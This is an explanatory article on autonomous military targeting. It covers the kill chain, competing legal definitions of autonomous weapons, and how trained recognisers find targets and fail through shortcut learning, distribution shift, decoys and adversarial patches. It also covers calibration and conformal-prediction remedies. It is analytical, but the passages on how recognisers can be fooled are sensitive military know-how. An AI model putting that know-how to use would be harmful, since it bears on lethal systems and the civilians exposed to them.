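# Autonomous targeting: how trained military systems recognise, judge and engage targets, and whether they can be trusted to

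## What autonomous targeting is and how an attack is decided

Autonomous targeting is the use of trained software to find military targets, judge whether they are threats, and propose or carry out attacks on them. The term covers very different systems, from a program that sorts satellite images and gives a staff officer a list of possible targets to a drone that flies to an area, picks out a vehicle and dives on it with nobody watching.

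Soldiers use "targeting" more broadly than newspapers do. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, contrasts the popular picture of a bomb hitting a building with British doctrine, which defines targeting as a "command process" that starts well before anyone uses force. Much of the AI now used in war supports those earlier stages. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that by 5 March 2026, about a week into its strikes on Iran, the United States had hit more than 2,000 targets, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours, and that US Central Command credited AI tools with helping its forces manage the data. The following month the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that allows for more AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine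 de ciblage militaire* (2026), which drew on documents seen by Bloomberg.

### One attack, step by step

Armed forces plan some attacks days ahead and improvise others against targets that appear unexpectedly. American doctrine divides an improvised attack into six steps, which soldiers call the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. This account follows an edition of the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* that the service has since updated, according to its *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026). Suppose a truck carrying rockets leaves a wood and turns onto a road.

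**Find.** Commanders have already set out which targets matter most and where they are likely to appear, and their staff have directed drones, aircraft and satellites to watch those places. One sensor picks up the truck, which at this stage is only a possible target. In the past an analyst had to notice it on a screen. A recogniser, a trained model that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as tank, truck or person, can now search far more footage than analysts could watch and mark the frames worth checking.

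**Fix.** The staff turn more sensors on the truck to establish what it is and exactly where. Positive identification happens in this step, which is also where Italy's reservation to the alliance's doctrine, in NATO (2016), places it. The US Air Force distinguishes three levels of identification: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, what its crew intends. Staff infer intent from signs such as the object's path relative to friendly forces. Software can merge reports from several sensors into one position and suggest a type. It helps least with allegiance and intent, since a rocket truck looks much the same whichever army owns it.

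**Track.** Someone has to keep track of the truck while others decide what to do about it. If the sensors lose it under trees, the staff must go back to the fix step and perhaps the find step, because the truck that comes out may be a different one. Tracking software follows an object from frame to frame and predicts where it will reappear. Analysts can also run recordings backwards to trace a vehicle to the camp it came from, which the Americans found useful in Iraq and Afghanistan.

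**Target.** In this step, people decide whether to attack. Staff check the truck against the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when a force may fire), estimate the harm to anyone nearby, choose a weapon and obtain approval. This can take longer than any other step. Decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets but leave the decision to a person, can shorten it by sorting candidates, matching them to available weapons and estimating damage. Approval for some sensitive targets comes from above the theatre commander. For other targets, commanders delegate approval to an aircrew and set criteria the crew must meet before releasing a weapon.

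**Engage.** Someone confirms again that the target is hostile, and the order goes to the weapon's operator. Commitment follows, after which the attack will go ahead unless someone or something stops it. Software can time the shot and steer the weapon onto the truck. In some weapons, it also selects the target at this late stage.

**Assess.** Staff use new sensor data from the scene to judge whether the truck is out of action or needs a second strike. Software can compare images from before and after the strike. A mistake means firing another weapon at a wreck or leaving a working launcher on the road.

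The steps overlap in practice, and sometimes the whole sequence has to fit into minutes. When the aircraft that first detects a target is also armed, the find and fix steps can happen almost together, and the crew may complete the target and engage steps without a lengthy approval. According to the US Air Force, moving faster leaves less time to coordinate and choose the right munition, which increases the risk to civilians and friendly troops. A small drone with its own camera, recogniser and warhead compresses the sequence the most, because one machine can perform every step up to the explosion.

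### Autonomy in one step and not in others

Engineers can automate each of these functions separately. CNAS (2021), from a Washington think tank, lists several that they have automated, including acquiring and tracking potential targets, alerting an operator to them, prioritising them, timing the shot and homing in at the end. Calling a weapon autonomous is therefore useful only if one specifies which functions are automated. A cruise missile that finds its own way to coordinates chosen by a planner is autonomous only in navigation. AeroVironment's Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a drone that circles and then crashes into its target. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, earlier versions could pursue a target by themselves after losing their data link, but a human operator had flown them up to the final dive.

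The argument over autonomous weapons concerns two functions above all, the selection of a target and the application of force to it. Three phrases describe where a person stands in relation to them:

- With a human **in the loop**, the weapon engages only what an operator has selected. The Pentagon's term is semi-autonomous.
- With a human **on the loop**, the weapon selects and engages by itself while an operator watches and can override it.
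- With a human **out of the loop**, the weapon selects and engages after activation with nobody supervising.

The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be hard to draw. The Pentagon lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" as well as a single target, and gives a particular formation of enemy tanks as an example. In a scenario from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is hard to say that a person selected those targets.

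A weapon's place on the scale also depends on its owner's orders. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, because the drone can carry out the whole mission by itself. Yet in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on each target. That policy puts the operator in the loop, although the drone could apparently operate without one.

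### The definitions from Geneva, Washington and the Red Cross

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). On 4 September 2026 their Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a report with a working definition in paragraph 25. Under that definition, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and other technical parts "operating together". The combination must be "capable of" finding a target, choosing it and attacking it with fatal results, all without its human operator stepping in. The lawyer Aurel Sari quotes and analyses the definition in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The phrase "operating together" was disputed during drafting.

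The American definition is shorter. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023, covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and expressly includes systems that an operator supervises and can override (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version said "human operator" and that the revision dropped the word "human". The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, emphasises that the American categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is. A White House memorandum in 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive.

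The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of war, defines autonomous weapons by what triggers them. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after a person activates it, applies force when sensor readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the shape, heat signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. As the ICRC (2026) points out, the user therefore does not know beforehand which person or object the weapon will hit, or the precise time and place of the strike. The definition excludes navigation, locking on to a target that someone has already chosen, and decision-support software.

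These texts all cover systems that select and engage targets without a person, but they differ on some cases. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles fits the American and Red Cross wordings, but it fits the Geneva one only if it is capable of killing someone. Read literally, though, the word "capable" also broadens the definition to include an Altius, however cautiously its owner operates it. Having a person set the target's parameters does not seem to take a system out of the definition, at least in the draft that preceded the September text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Telling a drone to attack any tank in a valley is therefore not the same as selecting a tank.

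### Mines, ship guns and radar hunters

None of the three definitions mentions artificial intelligence, and weapons that meet the Red Cross's definition have existed for a long time. The simplest is the landmine, which, once laid, is set off by a footstep or a wheel. Its target profile is weight alone, and the ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. Close-in weapon systems, the radar-directed guns that warships use against incoming missiles, detect, track and fire faster than a sailor could decide to. Active protection systems similarly defend vehicles against projectiles. In the early 1990s Israel had the Harpy, a loitering munition that detected and destroyed enemy radar emitters. Just Security considers it arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's technical definition.

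The ICRC finds that militaries generally aim such weapons only at things that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. It also finds that most operate only where civilians are absent or kept out, that many stay fixed in one place, and that a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are an exception in nearly all these respects. Armies used them with far fewer restrictions, the consequences for civilians were terrible, and states responded with treaties. That history suggests that limits on use are a large part of why the other systems have been tolerable. The ICRC now sees those limits under pressure, as loitering munitions and other offensive systems widen both the kinds of target and the situations of use.

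A weapon can use AI and still be unable to tell who or what is a legitimate target. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told Schogol, a reporter at the military news site Task & Purpose, that he believes America's adversaries are developing, for example, a weapon that fires automatically when its AI-enabled sensor detects movement. Such a weapon would be much like a longer-range mine, since anyone who happened to move could set it off.

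### From written rules to learned ones

The older systems mostly run on rules that engineers wrote by hand. A rule might be to fire at any object that is approaching the ship above a certain speed and within a certain range. The rule may be a bad one, and a friendly aircraft may satisfy it, but anyone can read it and work out in advance what will make the gun fire.

Nobody can write such a rule for "tank", because tanks come in many shapes and appear at every angle, under nets and behind walls. Engineers therefore use **supervised learning**. They collect many images, people label what each one contains, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs match the labels. The finished model then scores new images. Its internal numbers encode a rule for what counts as a tank, which no engineer wrote and no commander can read. The training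 images shaped that rule, and their accidental features did too.

A recogniser can make two kinds of error. A **false positive** is a non-target that it labels as a target, such as a bus it marks as a troop carrier. A **false negative** is a real target that it misses. Most recognisers give each object a score, and the user sets a threshold above which the object counts as a target. A vehicle that scores 0.8 counts as a target at a threshold of 0.7 but not at 0.9. With a higher threshold, the recogniser mislabels fewer buses but misses more troop carriers.

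**Reinforcement learning** suits problems in which a system must act over time and nobody can label the right action for each moment. People define a numerical reward for results such as surviving or scoring a hit. The software then tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and through training develops tactics that earn more reward.

Learning targets from images is also difficult because an object's function is hard to capture on camera. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, the United States defines a target as something that "performs a function for the threat". The US Air Force warns that staff usually cannot observe a target's functional characteristics directly and have to infer them, sometimes by speculating. A pickup truck carrying ammunition and one carrying melons may look nearly identical to the recogniser.

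### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law, limits every attack, whatever the weapon. Three of its rules matter most for targeting.

**Distinction** means that attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier who surrenders gains it. Whether a person may be attacked can therefore change within minutes, even if the person looks much the same.

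**Proportionality** forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The attacker has to compare two unlike things, and the value of the advantage depends on the state of the battle.

**Precautions in attack** are legal duties for those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

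These duties fall on people. The GGE on LAWS draft says that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". The ICRC holds that a human always makes the decision to launch, whatever a manufacturer may claim about a system "deciding". With an ordinary weapon, the commander can judge the strike that is about to happen. But a commander who releases an autonomous weapon at six o'clock may have to answer for a strike at eight, having judged its lawfulness before anyone knew which vehicle it would hit or who would be standing beside it.

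## How machines are trained to recognise targets, and why they fail in the field

How often a recogniser labels objects correctly depends on the images that engineers used for training, and on how closely the battlefield resembles them.

### From sensor to label

Recognition starts with a sensor. Daylight cameras give detailed pictures, and infrared cameras detect heat, so they work at night. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and builds an image of the ground from the echoes. It works in darkness and through cloud, but the image looks little like a photograph. A tank shows up as a cluster of bright points with a dark shadow behind it, and the pattern changes with the radar's viewing angle.

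People then label examples, usually by drawing a box round each vehicle or person and giving it a class. Labelling caused a lot of trouble for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme started in 2017 to search drone video with computer vision. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on the project, told The Wire China that volunteers from the armed services labelled inconsistently, and that some were so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. The agency that oversees part of Maven now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book.

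After training, the recogniser outputs boxes for each new image, each box with a class and a score. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven's software shows the boxes in yellow on a screen, where analysts check the labels. With video, tracking software uses an object's speed and direction to predict where its next box should be, then looks for a similar box near that spot. The software loses track of the object if the recogniser misses it for several frames. Manson says that on drone boats with a single camera, a drop of ocean spray can interfere with tracking.

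Earlier recognisers compared each new image with stored templates, which were reference images of each vehicle from many angles, and picked the closest fit. An engineer could inspect the template to see why a match had failed. But a tank with its turret turned or a net over it might fit its own template badly, and no library could cover every combination of such changes. Neural networks learn features that can still identify a vehicle despite some of this variation, though nobody can read the resulting rule. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Maven was the Pentagon's first attempt in a combat theatre to use neural networks at the level of the best commercial AI.

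Networks need far more examples than templates did, and armies often lack them. A company that builds driverless cars can film more pedestrians, but it is much harder to photograph Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles from every side, as Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* points out. An army may hold a great deal of overhead drone footage and very little of anything else. Some data was collected but could not be used. Maven's staff found several years of old drone video in cupboards and could not get it to work with current systems. The US Navy wiped the hard drives of its P-8 submarine-hunting aircraft after each mission.

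One way round the shortage is to simulate images. Engineers can render a digital model of a missile launcher from any angle and in any weather, and the images don't need labelling by hand because the vehicle in each one is already known. But Shaya (2026) notes in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* that simulated and measured radar images still differ. If most of the launcher images in a training set are simulated and most images of other vehicles are real, a network could score well by telling simulated images from real ones.

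### Precision, recall and the threshold

Precision and recall describe a recogniser's errors better than accuracy does. **Precision** is the share of the objects it marks as targets that are targets. **Recall** is the share of real targets that it marks.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts the real targets it marks, $FP$ the false positives and $FN$ the false negatives. Suppose an area holds 100 troop carriers among many other vehicles, and the user tries three thresholds on the same images.

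| Threshold | Objects marked | Troop carriers among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 150 | 90 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 88 | 75 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 52 | 50 | 96% | 50% |

The recogniser is the same in all three rows. Raising the threshold removes nearly all the false alarms and loses 40 troop carriers that the lowest setting had found. (Precision also depends on the base rate, meaning how common real targets are among everything the system examines.)

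Setting the threshold means judging which error is worse, and that depends on where the system is used. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, discuss planning for a war in the Pacific, where some officials would accept a recogniser that can detect a ship but not identify which one it is. These officials assume that civilian vessels will have had time to leave, which nobody could assume of civilians in a city.

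Press reports about military recognition systems seldom specify whether an accuracy figure is recall or precision, and the two can differ widely. A system that finds 80 of 100 vehicles and raises 100 false alarms has a recall of 80% but a precision of 44%. This may explain why accounts of Maven's first months seem to conflict. In December 2017 the trade site UAS Vision carried a report that the software identified people, cars and buildings correctly about 60% of the time a few days into its first field trials, and about 80% of the time just over a week later, after several updates. But Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, describes special operators in Somalia who found the software useless and disconnected it. Even after it began to help them, more than half of its detections were wrong.

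False alarms also increase with the area searched. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine. At that rate, analysts searching 100 square kilometres would have to reject 1,000 false detections.

Researchers use **average precision** to compare recognisers without choosing a threshold. They gradually lower the threshold, plot precision against recall, and take the area under the curve, so a perfect recogniser scores 100%. A box counts as correct only if the area it shares with the true box is a large enough fraction of the area the two cover together, usually at least half.

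Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* to test whether civilian images can make up for missing military ones. The researchers, from European defence firms and research institutes, took eight families of widely used detectors that others had trained on everyday photographs. They tested them on 3,316 video frames of people, cars and military vehicles, including T-72 tanks, filmed in France and in snowy Norway. The frames had never been public, so they could not have been in any model's training data.

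The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3%. Extra training on civilian drone footage of Chinese cities improved results on views from the air. It raised the score of one version of the strongest detector from 17.5% to 27.1% on those views, but lowered it from 26.9% to 18.9% on views from the ground. Small objects seen from the air were the hardest. On a stricter version of the measure, no model reached 10%.

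Some of these results are less damning than they look, because detectors that had never seen a tank tended to leave the gun barrel outside the box and were marked down for it, although they had found the tank. The detectors also did much better on objects that filled a large part of the frame. But the test was easier than real targeting, because it counted both tanks and family cars as "vehicle". The aerial footage all came from France and the ground footage all from Norway, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the viewpoint and how much from the place. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military recognisers still need military training data. They did not test the large models that handle both images and text, which might do better.

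### Learning the background instead of the vehicle

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* traces a popular story about a tank-spotting neural network back decades and concludes that it probably never happened. In the story, an army trained the network and got perfect results, but then someone noticed that all the tank photographs came from cloudy days and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The essay recommends using real examples of biased data instead, and military radar has a well-documented one.

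In the late 1990s, the US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released MSTAR, a data set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Researchers have used it as the main benchmark for recognising targets from radar for more than 25 years. In the standard test, the radar points 17 degrees below the horizontal in the training images and 15 degrees below in the test images. Modern networks identify the vehicle correctly in about 99% of the test images.

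Shaya trained a modern network on MSTAR images after blanking out the vehicles. Blanking the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 image left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could do so because MSTAR images of one type of vehicle often share the same background, as *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) explains. Researchers call this **shortcut learning**, in which a network learns whatever separates the classes in the training data, whether or not it relates to the object.

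Schumacher and colleagues had already warned in 2004 and 2005 that recognition methods were using the ground in MSTAR images as a cue, according to Shaya's survey of earlier work. Belloni and colleagues later took a network that scored 98% and removed the ground from its test images. Its score fell to 33%, nearly as low as the 27% it scored when they hid the vehicle instead. When Geng and colleagues swapped one patch of ground for another, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) adds that networks tend to rely on local texture more than on shape or outline, which makes the texture of grass and soil an easy cue.

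Shaya found the same shortcut in ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset meant to be harder than MSTAR, which is old and small. ATRNet-STAR covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. With the vehicle blanked out, the network still scored 63.3% on the standard test, where guessing would score 2.5%. That test divides the images at random, so near-duplicates of the same vehicle from neighbouring angles can end up in both the training and test data, which probably raises the score.

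A second test on the same data comes closer to what an army needs. The network was trained on vehicles in two simple landscapes, then tested on images from a factory area, a city and a wood. Accuracy was 96.8% on new images from the training landscapes and 22.8% in the new landscapes. When Shaya trained and tested on the vehicles alone, with most of the surroundings removed, accuracy in the new landscapes rose to 30.8%. The background was therefore misleading in a new place, but it explains only a small part of the fall in accuracy. The vehicles themselves evidently looked different enough in the new scenes that the network usually failed to recognise them.

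Pretraining on more radar data did not solve the problem. SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background more than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs did, and scored only 16.8% in the new landscapes. Shaya tested only one such model with one training recipe, and the two networks rank in the opposite order in the data set's official results. Both sets of results are still bad, and both networks score 99% on MSTAR, where neither weakness would show.

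### Deserts, jungle and snow

The change of landscape in that experiment is an example of **distribution shift**, a difference between the conditions in which a system is used and those in its training and test data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several kinds of shift. In what follows, $x$ is the image and $y$ is the correct label.

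- In a **covariate shift**, the images $p(x)$ change. Snow covers the fields, or a system trained on daytime pictures flies at night.
- In a **label shift**, the mix of classes $p(y)$ changes while each class looks the same as before. The enemy withdraws its tanks and the roads fill with buses.
- In a **concept shift**, the images stay the same and the right label $p(y \mid x)$ changes. A militia starts to carry rockets in the same white pickups that farmers drive.

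War produces all of these, often at once. Maven is the best-documented case, mostly through Manson's reporting. Its early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan in 2018 they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings. They improved with more data from the same places. Then the Americans tried them in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of yellow dust, and success rates fell from about 70% to 30% or lower.

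When the Maven team used its algorithms in Ukraine in early 2022, they could not recognise objects in snow. They also failed to recognise tanks and could not tell a working tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were useless for judging whether a strike had succeeded. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The team moved satellites to collect new images, photographed the long line of Russian armour on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms, and the scores began to recover. Of more than 1,500 algorithms, the team kept about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

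Retraining works, but it takes time and requires pictures of the enemy in the new place. Manson points out that these limits matter most in the first days of a war, when armies most want the speed that recognisers offer. Since 2023 the Pentagon has been collecting images of Chinese ships to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. By 2025 an algorithm could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, and officials showed this to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Manson has nonetheless heard that accuracy is "not where anyone would want it to be". In March 2026 she told Bateman that automatic target recognition on board American drones had not been successful. She attributed this partly to bureaucratic problems, as suppliers delivered algorithms late and it was hard to fit them to many kinds of drone.

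*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* cites a 2024 Bloomberg report that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, against 84% for human analysts of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. This seems to be the most recent public figure comparing the software with people, and it is hard to interpret. For years the Maven team had no human baseline. Its members also objected to the comparison, because software can search areas that no group of analysts could cover and pass on what it finds for checking. Software can also be faster on a single video. In one case an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the view of a drone that was about to strike, and Maven, run later on the same footage, detected him in less than a second.

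Such speed could save lives, but it is unclear whether it has done so on balance. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for the claim by Maven's advocates that the system has made targeting more accurate.

In field reports like these, many conditions change at once. Shaya isolated one of them, the angle from which the radar looks down. Shaya trained every network on 230 images per vehicle type and tested it at angles missing from its training data. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. Networks trained on a single angle scored between 83% and 89% at that angle.

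In a further experiment, Shaya gave the network images of 30 vehicle types at both a familiar and a new angle, and images of ten other types at the familiar angle only. When the angles were 45 degrees apart, the extra images of the 30 types reduced accuracy on the other ten at the new angle to 9.0%, from 22.4% when the network had seen no vehicle from that angle. It assigned 89.5% of the images of those ten to one of the 30 types. Apparently the network had learned to treat the new angle itself as evidence that a vehicle was one of the 30. If an army has photographed most vehicles from above, but not the ambulance, its recogniser could misidentify an ambulance seen from above.

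### Decoys, camouflage and adversarial images

Enemies also create shifts on purpose. Decoys are the oldest way, and they still fool people. In August 2022 the Washington Post, citing Ukrainian officials, reported that Russia had fired at least ten cruise missiles at wooden replicas of American rocket launchers after its drones spotted them. A recogniser trained to identify launchers by shape has no obvious advantage over the drone crews, since a good replica has the right shape. Armies publish little about how camouflage nets and paint affect trained recognisers.

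**Adversarial images** contain patterns computed to change a network's output. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling Automated Surveillance Cameras*, added a small patch with such a pattern to each person in a set of test photographs. A common detector then found only about a quarter of the people it had found before. With a patch of random noise it still found 87%, so most of the drop was due to the computed pattern. These patterns can also work on solid objects. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, photographed a 3D-printed model turtle with an adversarial pattern 100 times from different viewpoints, and a classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the pictures.

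Both groups had full access to the network they were attacking. An enemy usually does not, and a pattern that works on one network tends to work less well on another. The results also come from civilian networks from several years ago. They still show that a recogniser can fail on an image that a person would recognise easily, so its performance on ordinary scenes is a poor guide to its performance against an opponent.

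### When the confidence score is wrong too

Recognisers can give high confidence scores to their mistakes, which makes it harder for analysts to pick out the doubtful cases. In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a test of an experimental recogniser that engineers had trained on images of a single surface-to-surface missile seen at a slant. They then gave it images from a different sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its confidence was 90%. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

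These are round figures from a speech, given without the number of images or the details of scoring. Military Times later exaggerated the result, writing that the system scored 25% "in real conditions", although Defense One had described a test of an experimental program. The pattern is still believable because the change of angle resembles the one in Shaya's experiments.

**Calibration** is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Of all the objects that a well-calibrated recogniser labels with 80% confidence, 80% carry the correct label. The usual measure of the mismatch is the **expected calibration error**. Engineers take $n$ test predictions and sort them into $M$ bins by confidence, for example all those between 80% and 90%. For each bin $B_m$ they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers, then average the differences, giving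 fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

A perfectly calibrated system has a calibration error of 0. If every prediction in Simpson's test had a confidence of 0.90 and a quarter were correct, the predictions would all fall into one bin and the error would be $|0.25 - 0.90| = 0.65$.

A low calibration error does not make a recogniser good. If 10% of the vehicles in an area are targets, a program that gives every vehicle a 10% chance of being one is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell targets from other vehicles. The measure also averages over everything in the test, so good calibration on common vehicles such as trucks can hide bad calibration on rare ones such as ambulances.

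### Three remedies and what they assume

**Temperature scaling** corrects confidence after training. For each class, a network first computes a raw score $z_i$, and a standard formula turns these into probabilities that add up to 1. The correction divides all the raw scores by one number $T$, the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

With raw scores of 4, 1 and 1 for tank, truck and bus, the network's confidence in "tank" is 91% at $T = 1$ and 69% at $T = 2$. Changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Engineers choose the value of $T$ that makes confidence best fit the results on labelled images held back from training.

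Temperature scaling takes little compute and often works very well, provided that the held-back images resemble those the system will meet. If they all come from the desert, $T$ corrects for overconfidence in the desert, but not necessarily elsewhere. If Simpson's engineers had tuned the temperature on slanted views of a single missile, where the program did well, they would have had no reason to lower its confidence much, and it would have kept giving high scores to the views from above. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested how well calibration holds up on civilian images that they blurred and distorted by increasing amounts. Calibration got worse as the distortion grew, and temperature scaling on clean images did not prevent it.

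**Out-of-distribution detection** tries to notice when an input differs from the training data. A standard recogniser must divide 100% of its confidence among the classes it knows, even when the object belongs to none of them. Without a special mechanism, it cannot identify inputs that differ greatly from its training data, according to *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025). The detector adds a second score for how unusual the image is, based for example on how far its features lie from those of the training images. If the score exceeds a set limit, the system withholds its label and passes the image to a person. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares such tools on both effectiveness and speed, which matters in targeting because the warning must come before the strike.

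This works only if the change affects the features that the detector measures. Snow probably does, but a tank without its turret may still look much like a tank, and a decoy is built to look familiar. The method cannot detect concept shift. If the militia's pickups look exactly like the farmers', the images cannot show that the right label has changed. The method is also of little practical use in a new theatre, where almost everything is unusual, because a detector that flags every image leaves all the work to the analysts.

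Shaya proposes a simpler check for radar. The operator always knows the angle from which the radar took an image, and which angles the library covers for each vehicle. When the gap between the image's angle and those in the library is large for any candidate vehicle, the system should defer to an analyst. This doesn't require a better network and would have caught the change of view in Simpson's test, though it would not catch changes caused by snow.

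**Conformal prediction** offers what looks like a guarantee. Instead of one label it gives a set, such as "tank or tractor", and promises that the set will contain the correct label at least, say, 90% of the time. The common version goes as follows:

1. Engineers collect $n$ labelled images that played no part in training.
2. For each one they compute $s_i = 1 - p(\text{correct label})$, which is high when the network gave the right answer a low probability.
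3. They sort these values and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the error rate they will accept. Call it $q$.
4. For a new image, the set contains every label whose probability is at least $1 - q$.

The result is

$$P(\text{correct label is in the set}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

The guarantee holds for any network, however bad, but a poor one produces larger sets. An operator who sees five labels in a set can tell that the identification is uncertain. The proof assumes that the new image comes from the same source as the $n$ earlier ones. Its value of $s$ is then equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking, so it exceeds $q$ with a probability of at most $\alpha$.

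The guarantee is an average over all images. A system can reach 90% coverage overall while leaving out the correct label for half of the ambulances, if ambulances are rare enough. Engineers can fix this by calibrating each class separately, but they then need enough examples of every class. A shift in conditions does more damage, because the proof assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images. If a system calibrated on desert tanks meets snow-covered ones, nearly all their values of $s$ can lie above $q$, and the true coverage may be 30% while the screen still shows 90%. Statisticians have extended the method to covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration images that resemble the new conditions. This requires knowing how the distribution has changed and having some calibration images that resemble the new ones.

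With a few hundred labelled images from the new theatre, engineers could refit the temperature and recompute $q$ in an afternoon, but collecting those images takes longer. The Maven team had easier conditions in Ukraine, where it could photograph a stationary column of Russian armour and was not part of the army under attack.

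## Judging whether a recognised object is a threat

Threat identification means judging what an object is, whose it is and whether it is hostile, so a correct label is only the first step. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of the Patriot missile system and its relatives, describes their work in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) as a chain of four questions: "What is it?", "Whose is it?", "Is it hostile?" and "Is it a valid target?" A recogniser helps answer the first, but the others need evidence from outside the picture. When that evidence was missing or wrong, American forces shot down friendly jets in 2003 and again in 2024.

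### The evidence beyond the label

For aircraft, the most direct evidence comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a ship or ground station sends a radio signal and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes five modes, some of them encrypted. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence of a friend, but the lack of a reply is weaker evidence of an enemy, because neither a hostile missile nor a friendly jet with a failed power supply will reply.

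Radar provides speed and course. A ballistic missile falls faster and more steeply than an airliner descends, and Patriot's software uses speed, range, altitude, angle of descent and whether the aircraft is flying as one of a pair, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Planners can set corridors for returning aircraft, so a jet at the expected height and location is probably one of their own. An aircraft's behaviour, such as turning away from a ship, can also be evidence. Intelligence covers what the sensors cannot show, including which missiles the enemy owns and which flights are due back.

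A truck on a road has no military transponder to interrogate, so judgements about ground vehicles depend much more on location, behaviour and intelligence, which are harder to quantify than speed.

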